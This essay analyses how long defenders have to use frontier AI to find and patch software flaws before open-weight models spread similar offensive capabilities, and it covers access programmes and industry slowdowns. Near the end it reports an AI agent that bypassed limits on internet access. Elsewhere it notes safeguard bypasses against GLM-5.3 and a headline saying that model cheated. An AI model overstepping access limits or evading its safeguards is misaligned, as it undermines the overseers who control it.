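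Even if better AI models could find and fix flaws instantly, installing the fixes on the industrial equipment would take 9 weeks longer than the time available before capabilities spread. The length of every stage is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that a fix exists, which is often false for flaws in AI models themselves.

### How long the window lasts

The window for putting defences in place closes, at the latest, when an open-weight model with the capability is released, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. The window can close sooner if, for example, somebody steals a closed model's parameters.

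In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The figure of 17 weeks comes from this estimate.

The gap looks longer in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking.

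AISI also found that attacks become cheaper once open-weight models catch up. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. The same amount of computation cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had just over 20 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

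Whether the window had closed depends on how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe GLM-5.3 as similarly strong at building exploits. Simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test based on Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, but they also cite a US government assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

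Other testers put GLM-5.3 further behind. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cyber skills, so it matched the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a large jump, about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, so a rival would have had to improve a lot in 20 weeks to match it.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with one released in December 2025. That suggests open-weight models lag closed ones by about eight months.

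These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is better at writing a single exploit than at running a long attack. Z.ai had trained it specifically on security tasks, which may have closed the gap faster for some skills than for others. Some of its scores may also overstate its ability. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code.

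Security researchers at Lyptus Research measured the gap differently, using the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model can do. According to The Decoder, they put open models 5.7 months behind and found that the length of these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Source | What testers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 17 weeks |
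| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months, or 17 to 22 weeks |
| The Decoder | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months, or 25 weeks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months, or 26 to 30 weeks |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months, or 30 weeks |
| Help Net Security | Attacks with several dependent stages | About 8 months, or 35 weeks |

If open models lag closed ones by L months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every D months, then closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open ones can. Lyptus's figures for L and D are equal, so the ratio is 2. Defenders with the best models would keep this advantage as long as neither figure changed, even though open models would gain each skill within months.

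The longer lag on multi-stage attacks may be the right one to use for the industrial equipment in the example, because an attacker usually has to get through an office network before reaching the machinery. The 34 weeks of work would just fit in a 35-week window but not in a 30-week one.

### Measured times for each stage

Two weeks is a realistic time for finding flaws in the browser. In a project with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025.

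Patching can take less than the assumed six weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports on the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, puts the average time to patch a serious flaw found by the model at two weeks. But that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The average will rise as the remaining flaws are patched.

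The time taken to install fixes varies most. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so one week is a fair estimate for most of their users, though some update much later. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect users who update late.

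Large companies are slower to patch. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 firms take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat was launching a patching project at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but even that estimate is well under 17 weeks.

The next table repeats the original calculation with these figures. The company row uses the browser's finding and fixing times, and the industrial row is still based on assumptions.

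| System | Finding | Fixing | Installing | Total | Time left in a 17-week window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, assumed | 2 weeks | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 weeks |
| Browser, measured | 2 weeks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 12 weeks |
| Large company's computers | 2 weeks | 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 weeks |
| Industrial equipment, assumed | 2 weeks | 6 | 26 | 34 | None; 17 weeks late |

Operators can protect equipment that is slow to be patched with measures that don't depend on a patch, and they can put these in place before anyone finds a particular flaw. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs that help staff notice an intrusion.

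### A published fix starts a shorter race

A published fix also helps attackers, as Anand's 30-minute React exploit showed. Users therefore have to install it before someone turns it into an exploit, however much of the original window is left. The calculation omits this second deadline and treats installation as only the last stage of the original window.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how long this takes with GLM-5.3. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix often appears in its source code before users receive the update that contains it. They gave the model these fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the version that people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read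 files on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation.

A browser with weekly updates therefore passes the 17-week test but can still fail this one, because a week is much longer than 12 hours.

The attacks were harder than one would guess from the price. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation. But an attacker who copies the method won't pay for all the experiments that led to it.

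Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. When Anthropic gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits that took full control of the system. It also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Some organisations have started to ship fixes faster. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH that November, the US government gave its agencies three days to patch it.

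### Where the repairs pile up

By late May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, to give defenders early access.

Anthropic keeps two public records of the open-source work, a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. On 22 May, the dashboard showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and that 97 had been patched. In September, Patrick Garrity, who studies vulnerabilities at the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on the dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet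 Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count for November.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Patched, by the dashboard | Fixed, by the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | — |
| September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The two records may differ partly because projects sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, but Garrity found other inconsistencies between them. Bruce Schneier had complained months earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the number of patches was oddly low and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

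Even on the dashboard's higher figures, most of the flaws reported by 22 May had no known patch by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3. If all 421 patches by September were for flaws among the 1,596 reported by that date, about 74 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch roughly 15 weeks later, when GLM-5.3 was already available.

The dashboard also gives a rough speed for each stage. Between 22 May and 2 November, a little over 23 weeks, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, or about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. At 23 patches a week, the 4,458 reported flaws still without a known patch in November would take nearly four years to clear, even with no new reports.

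Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw, because people first have to check what the model found. In October, Anthropic told maintainers that its capacity to check findings was the bottleneck, and it launched a tool that lets them request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers get reports sooner this way but have to do more of the checking.

Maintainers were already struggling, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down so that they could design patches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of internet traffic, rose from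 about 9 a month to roughly 70.

Some unrepaired findings are not dangerous. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were confirmed as minor.

Attackers also use only a small fraction of public flaws. Hackaday notes that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 had been added to the US government's list of known exploited flaws. Defenders with limited time can start with that list. But it reflects what attackers chose when exploits were expensive, and they may use a wider range of flaws now that exploits cost far less.

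Organisations that own their code have done much better than volunteers at fixing security flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by November, after averaging around 100 a month in 2025. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, which they can do without persuading an outside maintainer.

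The backlog therefore comes largely from a shortage of people to check and repair open-source software, which money can reduce. In May, Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. In July, the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure. Both began after defenders first got Mythos Preview, so defenders spent part of their head start organising the response.

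### Why leaders get capabilities first

Defenders have a window at all because of the economics of training AI models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. They write performance as

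p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on computing and f describes how well that money turns into performance. Better chips and training methods raise f over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more, so the richest developers also move ahead.

Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most, and then spread. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection depends on how long this spread takes, and that leading developers could use that time to build defences with their stronger models. They add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that better models won't be enough to defend against them.

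Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can use the model without paying to train it, so a capability can spread almost immediately. GLM-5.3 spread this way, and attackers did not have to wait for training to become cheap.

Pilz and colleagues also discuss performance ceilings. Once a task is nearly solved, a leader gains little from a better model and others catch up. A ceiling could help software defenders. If a strong model finds every flaw in a program and the owner fixes them all, a weaker model that arrives later has nothing left to find. The owner would have to check new code the same way before shipping it, because every change can add flaws.

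Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. She argued that stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading should not be the main strategy, because the cost of reproducing them keeps falling. In her view, governments should treat a frontier model's new ability as a warning and use the buffer to make society more resilient.

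Her argument works best when the buffer lasts longer than the adaptation takes. Four to eight months is enough for a well-staffed company to search its software for flaws and repair them, but not to replace old controllers in power stations. Governments would have to begin slow adaptations before the frontier model appears, acting on a forecast instead of a demonstrated capability.

### Do faster models favour attackers?

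Some analysts think AI progress favours attackers because it speeds up attack more than defence. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in a memo that attackers would benefit disproportionately because companies had not designed their patching and response processes for such fast attacks (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026).

Suppose an attacker needs 60 days to turn a patch into an exploit, and a company needs 40 days to test and install the patch. The company is protected 20 days before the exploit is ready. AI then makes the attacker 30 times faster, so the exploit takes 2 days. If the company still needs 40 days because its managers approve changes at a monthly meeting, it is exposed for 38 days. AI may have made the company's programmers 30 times faster as well, but the company still has to wait for the meeting.

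Companies have good reasons for some of these delays, because a faulty update can disrupt their own systems, whereas an attacker whose exploit crashes can try again. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April security update from Microsoft that could make some servers restart repeatedly, including those that control logins for a whole network. Microsoft issued a correction within days, but a company that had installed the update everywhere at once could have locked out its own staff.

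In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy. He also collects nine arguments that defenders have it, such as their control over the design of their own networks. He considers how AI might change each argument and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

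The argument from human delay depends on the delays staying fixed, but several have already shortened. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security patches in 2026, and both major browsers switched to weekly updates. Mozilla's staff put other work aside to make time for repairs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla has skilled full-time staff and a browser that updates itself, so its experience is a best case.

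AI can also let defenders remove many flaws at once. In 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, used AI to port its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust, unlike Zig, is memory-safe, so a successful port removes many undiscovered flaws without a report, review or separate patch for each.

Old code was the main obstacle to this kind of protection, and even Google's gains on Android came mostly from new code. If AI can translate old code in days, defenders could remove a whole class of flaws within one 17-week window.

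One fast port is weak evidence that others will go equally well. A quick translation may carry old errors into parts of the program where programmers have switched off Rust's checks. It may also introduce new mistakes in the program's behaviour that Rust's memory checks won't catch. Developers need thorough tests to find these mistakes, and many older programs have few. Users still have to install the new version, so a port of a power station's software might have to wait for a planned shutdown, just as a patch would.

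### Slow defences and slow attacks

The reactor programme would have failed if it had had only 17 weeks. At its average of roughly 2.4 conversions or closures a year, it would have dealt with less than one reactor in that time. It could take decades because the ability to build a bomb from the fuel did not spread to everyone within a few months of the first country having it.

The 100-day target for vaccines, a little over 14 weeks, is almost three weeks shorter than the window. But developers can't make a vaccine for a new pathogen until they know what the pathogen is, so most of the 100 days would come after an attack had begun. Health services would then have to give people the doses, which is the equivalent of installing a patch. Before an attack, governments can use the window for preparation that suits many pathogens, such as building vaccine factories and testing wastewater.

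Biological attackers are slow too, and the condition should allow for this:

finding + fixing + installing < defence window + time to carry out an attack

For the Firefox attacks, the extra time was 12 to 48 hours. In biology it could be months, because a person with good instructions still has to learn to grow cells, handle genetic material and recognise when an experiment has gone wrong.

A randomised trial published in 2026 measured how much AI helps with that work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models available in mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

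The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a later analysis of the combined results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit or a small handicap. Most novices failed with or without AI, which supports the view that laboratory skill slows attackers down.

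That delay may already be shorter with newer models. More than a year after the trial, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. The delay is also shorter for a trained virologist, who has the practical skills the novices lacked. A defence planned around the novices' failure rate would leave too little time to stop an attacker with that training.

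## What changes when a few firms control the technology

Defenders get a head start only if the company that built a new model lets them use it early. In the biosecurity precedents, by contrast, governments paid for much of the work and largely decided what to develop first. They had this control because few other customers wanted an anthrax drug in bulk.

AI companies have private investors and many customers besides the government. A government can still pay for protective work, but it can't set the pace of frontier AI by deciding what to fund.

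### What public money can and cannot move

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

Public funding for AI safety is far smaller than the four firms' spending. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that later became AISI. A budget ten times that size would still be less than the four firms spend in a day.

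AI companies also pay for some protection themselves. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities and small banks, which it aimed for them to use within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it offered selected defenders up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

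| Money for protection | Amount | Time the four firms take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield, over ten years from 2004 | $5.6 billion | Just under 3 days |
| Biodefence at the National Institutes of Health, per year after the 2001 expansion | $1.5 billion | 18 hours |
| OpenAI's subsidised access | $1 billion | 12 hours |
| Britain's AI taskforce, initial funding | £100 million | About an hour and a half |
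| Anthropic's credits for Mythos Preview | $100 million | A little over an hour |
| Anthropic's donations to open-source security | $4 million | 3 minutes |

The comparison is rough because some of the four firms' data centres run search engines and office software, and the BioShield money would be worth more in today's dollars. But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close.

A $100 million grant would add about 0.014 per cent to the four firms' spending, too little to noticeably change how fast AI advances. The same money would pay 500 security engineers $200,000 each for a year, and open-source projects have a long backlog of known flaws for them to fix. Public money is most useful where the companies spend little and the work is short of people.

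Withholding public money has even less effect on a field that has private backers. Sandberg gives the example of human embryo research in the United States. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms embryos. The field continued with private money and with funding from several states that wanted to keep researchers from moving abroad. Frontier AI depends far less on federal grants than embryo research did.

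The companies' contributions are also worth less to some defenders than their stated value. A company values credits at its own prices, and recipients can spend them only on that company's models. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later and stronger model, 68 per cent less. Maintainers can use credits to find flaws and draft repairs, but not to cover their living expenses. Anthropic's first offer contained 25 times as much credit as cash, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further $35 million fund, also in credits, for people who help open-source maintainers.

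OpenAI's non-profit parent could become a very large funder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025, but that the non-profit granted only $7.6 million in 2024. Spending 1 per cent of that stake each year would provide $1.3 billion, close to what the National Institutes of Health spent on biodefence after the anthrax letters. But the non-profit's board also oversees the company, and the non-profit's wealth depends on the company's value. The board would face a conflict of interest if the best protective project reduced demand for OpenAI's products.

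### From paying for research to granting access

A government can get a vaccine sooner by funding it earlier. Funding can't put defence first in the same way when one AI model has both defensive and offensive skills, because both arrive when the model is finished. Whoever controls the model can still release it to defenders before anyone else, so early access becomes the main way to give defence a head start.

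Anthropic first used this power in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview. The company named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software.

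In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company wanted industries the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare, and suppliers whose code many others rely on. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether the choices matched the criteria.

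Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the two companies to keep hacking skills away from criminals and still earn money from their strongest models.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced this invitation list with an application system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each with different safeguards on the same models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red.

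| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Identity check; a decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 users; background checks; evidence of past security work |
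| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Anthropic's Defense tier | Organisations, governments and individuals over 18 | OpenAI reviews each request |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | Approved organisations | A further approval for the most specialised model |

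Anthropic and OpenAI both limit access by default to an organisation's internal work. Anthropic lets a security firm use the model to serve clients only after a second approval, and only if the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. These rules stop an approved firm from quietly reselling the model to thousands of unvetted customers. They also give the two companies, which sell security products of their own, a say over which security firms can offer the best tools.

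Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access, and its criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. In September, OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government body in the United States at half price. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members of the original Glasswing group moved straight into the Specialized tier, while new applicants must pass a review with no target date.

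Governments can override the companies that control the technology. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval. Governments that buy vaccines have never had this kind of power, since they can stop a shipment but can't disable doses that a hospital has already given.

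### The dual-use gap

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. One workspace can serve many people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most of those who will need access did not have it.

Some writers call the resulting problem the "dual-use gap". As models improve, they help defenders do more good and attackers do more harm. These effects don't cancel out, because they fall on different people. A large bank gets the better defences, while a three-person company or a volunteer who maintains a popular program faces better attacks with the same defences as before. Critics therefore question who is included in the promise that good AI will protect "us".

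An invented example shows how much unequal access to the best models can matter. Suppose 100 organisations each suffer an average of one break-in every ten years, for a total of 10 a year. AI then makes attackers four times as successful, but makes any organisation with access to the best models four times as hard to break into. If 20 organisations have access, they still suffer 2 break-ins a year between them, but the other 80 now suffer 32, bringing the total to 34.

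Making the defensive tool twice as good would reduce the total by one, to 33, while giving the original tool to another 20 organisations would reduce it by six, to 28. On these numbers, a funder should care more about spreading existing defences than improving them.

The example leaves out shared software, so it makes the gap look wider than it is. When Microsoft or the Linux developers use a restricted model to remove a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to the model. Anthropic's preference for suppliers of widely used code therefore makes good sense. But it does little for a town council with a badly configured network or a factory that runs custom software, because nobody else will search those systems for flaws.

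Some small defenders can now get access. Open-source maintainers can apply as individuals for Anthropic's Defense tier, which includes the Mythos models. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. These identity checks will put off maintainers who work under a pseudonym. Access is harder for a new security testing firm, which must have been registered for at least a year to join the Red Team tier unless it has a recognised accreditation or a public record of finding flaws.

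OpenAI's terms leave individuals further behind on its newest models. Individuals can join Daybreak Blue, which gets them fewer refusals on several older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users, and individuals can't apply for Red. A volunteer who passes OpenAI's checks therefore gets the same version of Astra as the general public. That version will still review code and help with patches, but it won't do more sensitive work, such as testing whether a suspected flaw is exploitable. Volunteers need such tests to sort real reports from false ones.

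OpenAI is running a pilot scheme with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with computer security. The scheme pairs access to a model with training and hands-on help, at first for a small group of public agencies and water systems. This may do more for a town council than a model alone would. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI also offered water utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help, and staff used this support to test repairs while the water kept running.

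### Reserving computing power for defence

Some supporters of defensive acceleration want AI companies to reserve part of their computing power for protection. A company with powerful models can use them to do work for customers, to build stronger models, or to research alignment and defences against hacking and disease. The first two uses make money, so a company under competitive pressure will tend to neglect the third unless it has committed to it in advance. It could write a fixed share of computing power into its charter, or let a separate safety body decide how to use that share.

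If an AI company promised a share of its resources to defence, it would provide more money than any public budget can. Those resources would also grow as the company's models improved, which would help defence keep up with fast-moving AI. But a company that kept such a promise alone would fall behind rivals that made none. The proposal is therefore for companies to agree on a common share through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

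In the best-known attempt, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the pledge covered only what it already had. If the total had grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2 per cent of it.

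The cyber programmes come closer to what the proposal asks for, since the $1 billion of subsidised access is largely computing power set aside for defenders. But the access lasts six months, and OpenAI can decide not to renew it. For outsiders to be able to check a commitment, the company would have to specify a share of its current computing power, publish how much it used and on what, and keep to the commitment even when its financial results are poor.

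### Whether a few firms can slow down together

In principle, a handful of companies can agree on a pace, which thousands of software vendors can't. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate on one. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and 17 days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

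The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee follow up on any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. It also does not limit how fast anyone develops a model.

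Each slowdown in 2026 was a single company's decision. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September, according to Press Trust of India, it paused other training and tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of November, OpenAI's access rules listed GPT-6.2 Astra.

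Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next flagship model's main training from November to January because it judged that the model needed stronger safeguards than the company could yet provide. It had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It promised to wait longer if progress by January was poor. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

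These pauses show that a single company can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but not that companies can wait together. A delay by the leaders alone may even shorten the defence window. If closed models lead open-weight ones by 17 weeks and the leading companies lose six weeks while everyone else keeps going, defenders have only 11 weeks with the next capability before attackers can download it. Open-weight developers learn from the leaders, so they would probably slow down a little too, and the window would then shrink by less than six weeks. Companies can avoid this problem by delaying only the public release while defenders keep their access.

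Competition law is an obstacle to anything more ambitious. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. A lawsuit had already accused four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

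Officials were friendlier to cooperation on security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a specific concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which competitors may usually share technical information about cyber threats. That statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Companies in the United States can therefore be fairly confident that they may share defences, but much less confident that they may jointly slow down, although Bostrom's original policy called for both. Lawyers and business groups were still arguing over joint slowdowns in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

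Amodei proposes replacing agreements between companies with a law. His November proposals include compulsory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies cited their own pauses when arguing for stricter rules. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

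David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that would ruin small ones. He has a point about motive, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing 11 days before the essay, and a company that has already slowed down benefits if the law makes its rivals do the same. But a rule that benefits a company can still reduce risk. The difficulty is deciding whom the rule should cover. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection, but the exemption could also cover models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

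### Many funders or a few gatekeepers

In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, twenty groups had a 64 per cent chance of making at least one harmful mistake. With four equally fallible groups, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. Suppose each group also has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of a protective project and funding it. The chance that at least one group funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, with twenty groups, but only 34 per cent with four.

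In Sandberg's view, protective work is more likely when there are many independent funders. Ideally, few actors could release dangerous models and many could pay for defences. This is possible in principle, since charities, governments and software companies can fund defensive work without building a frontier model. But restricted access weakens this arrangement, because it lets a few companies veto projects they are not paying for. A foundation that wants to use the best models to repair hospital software, for example, needs a grantee whom Anthropic or OpenAI will approve.

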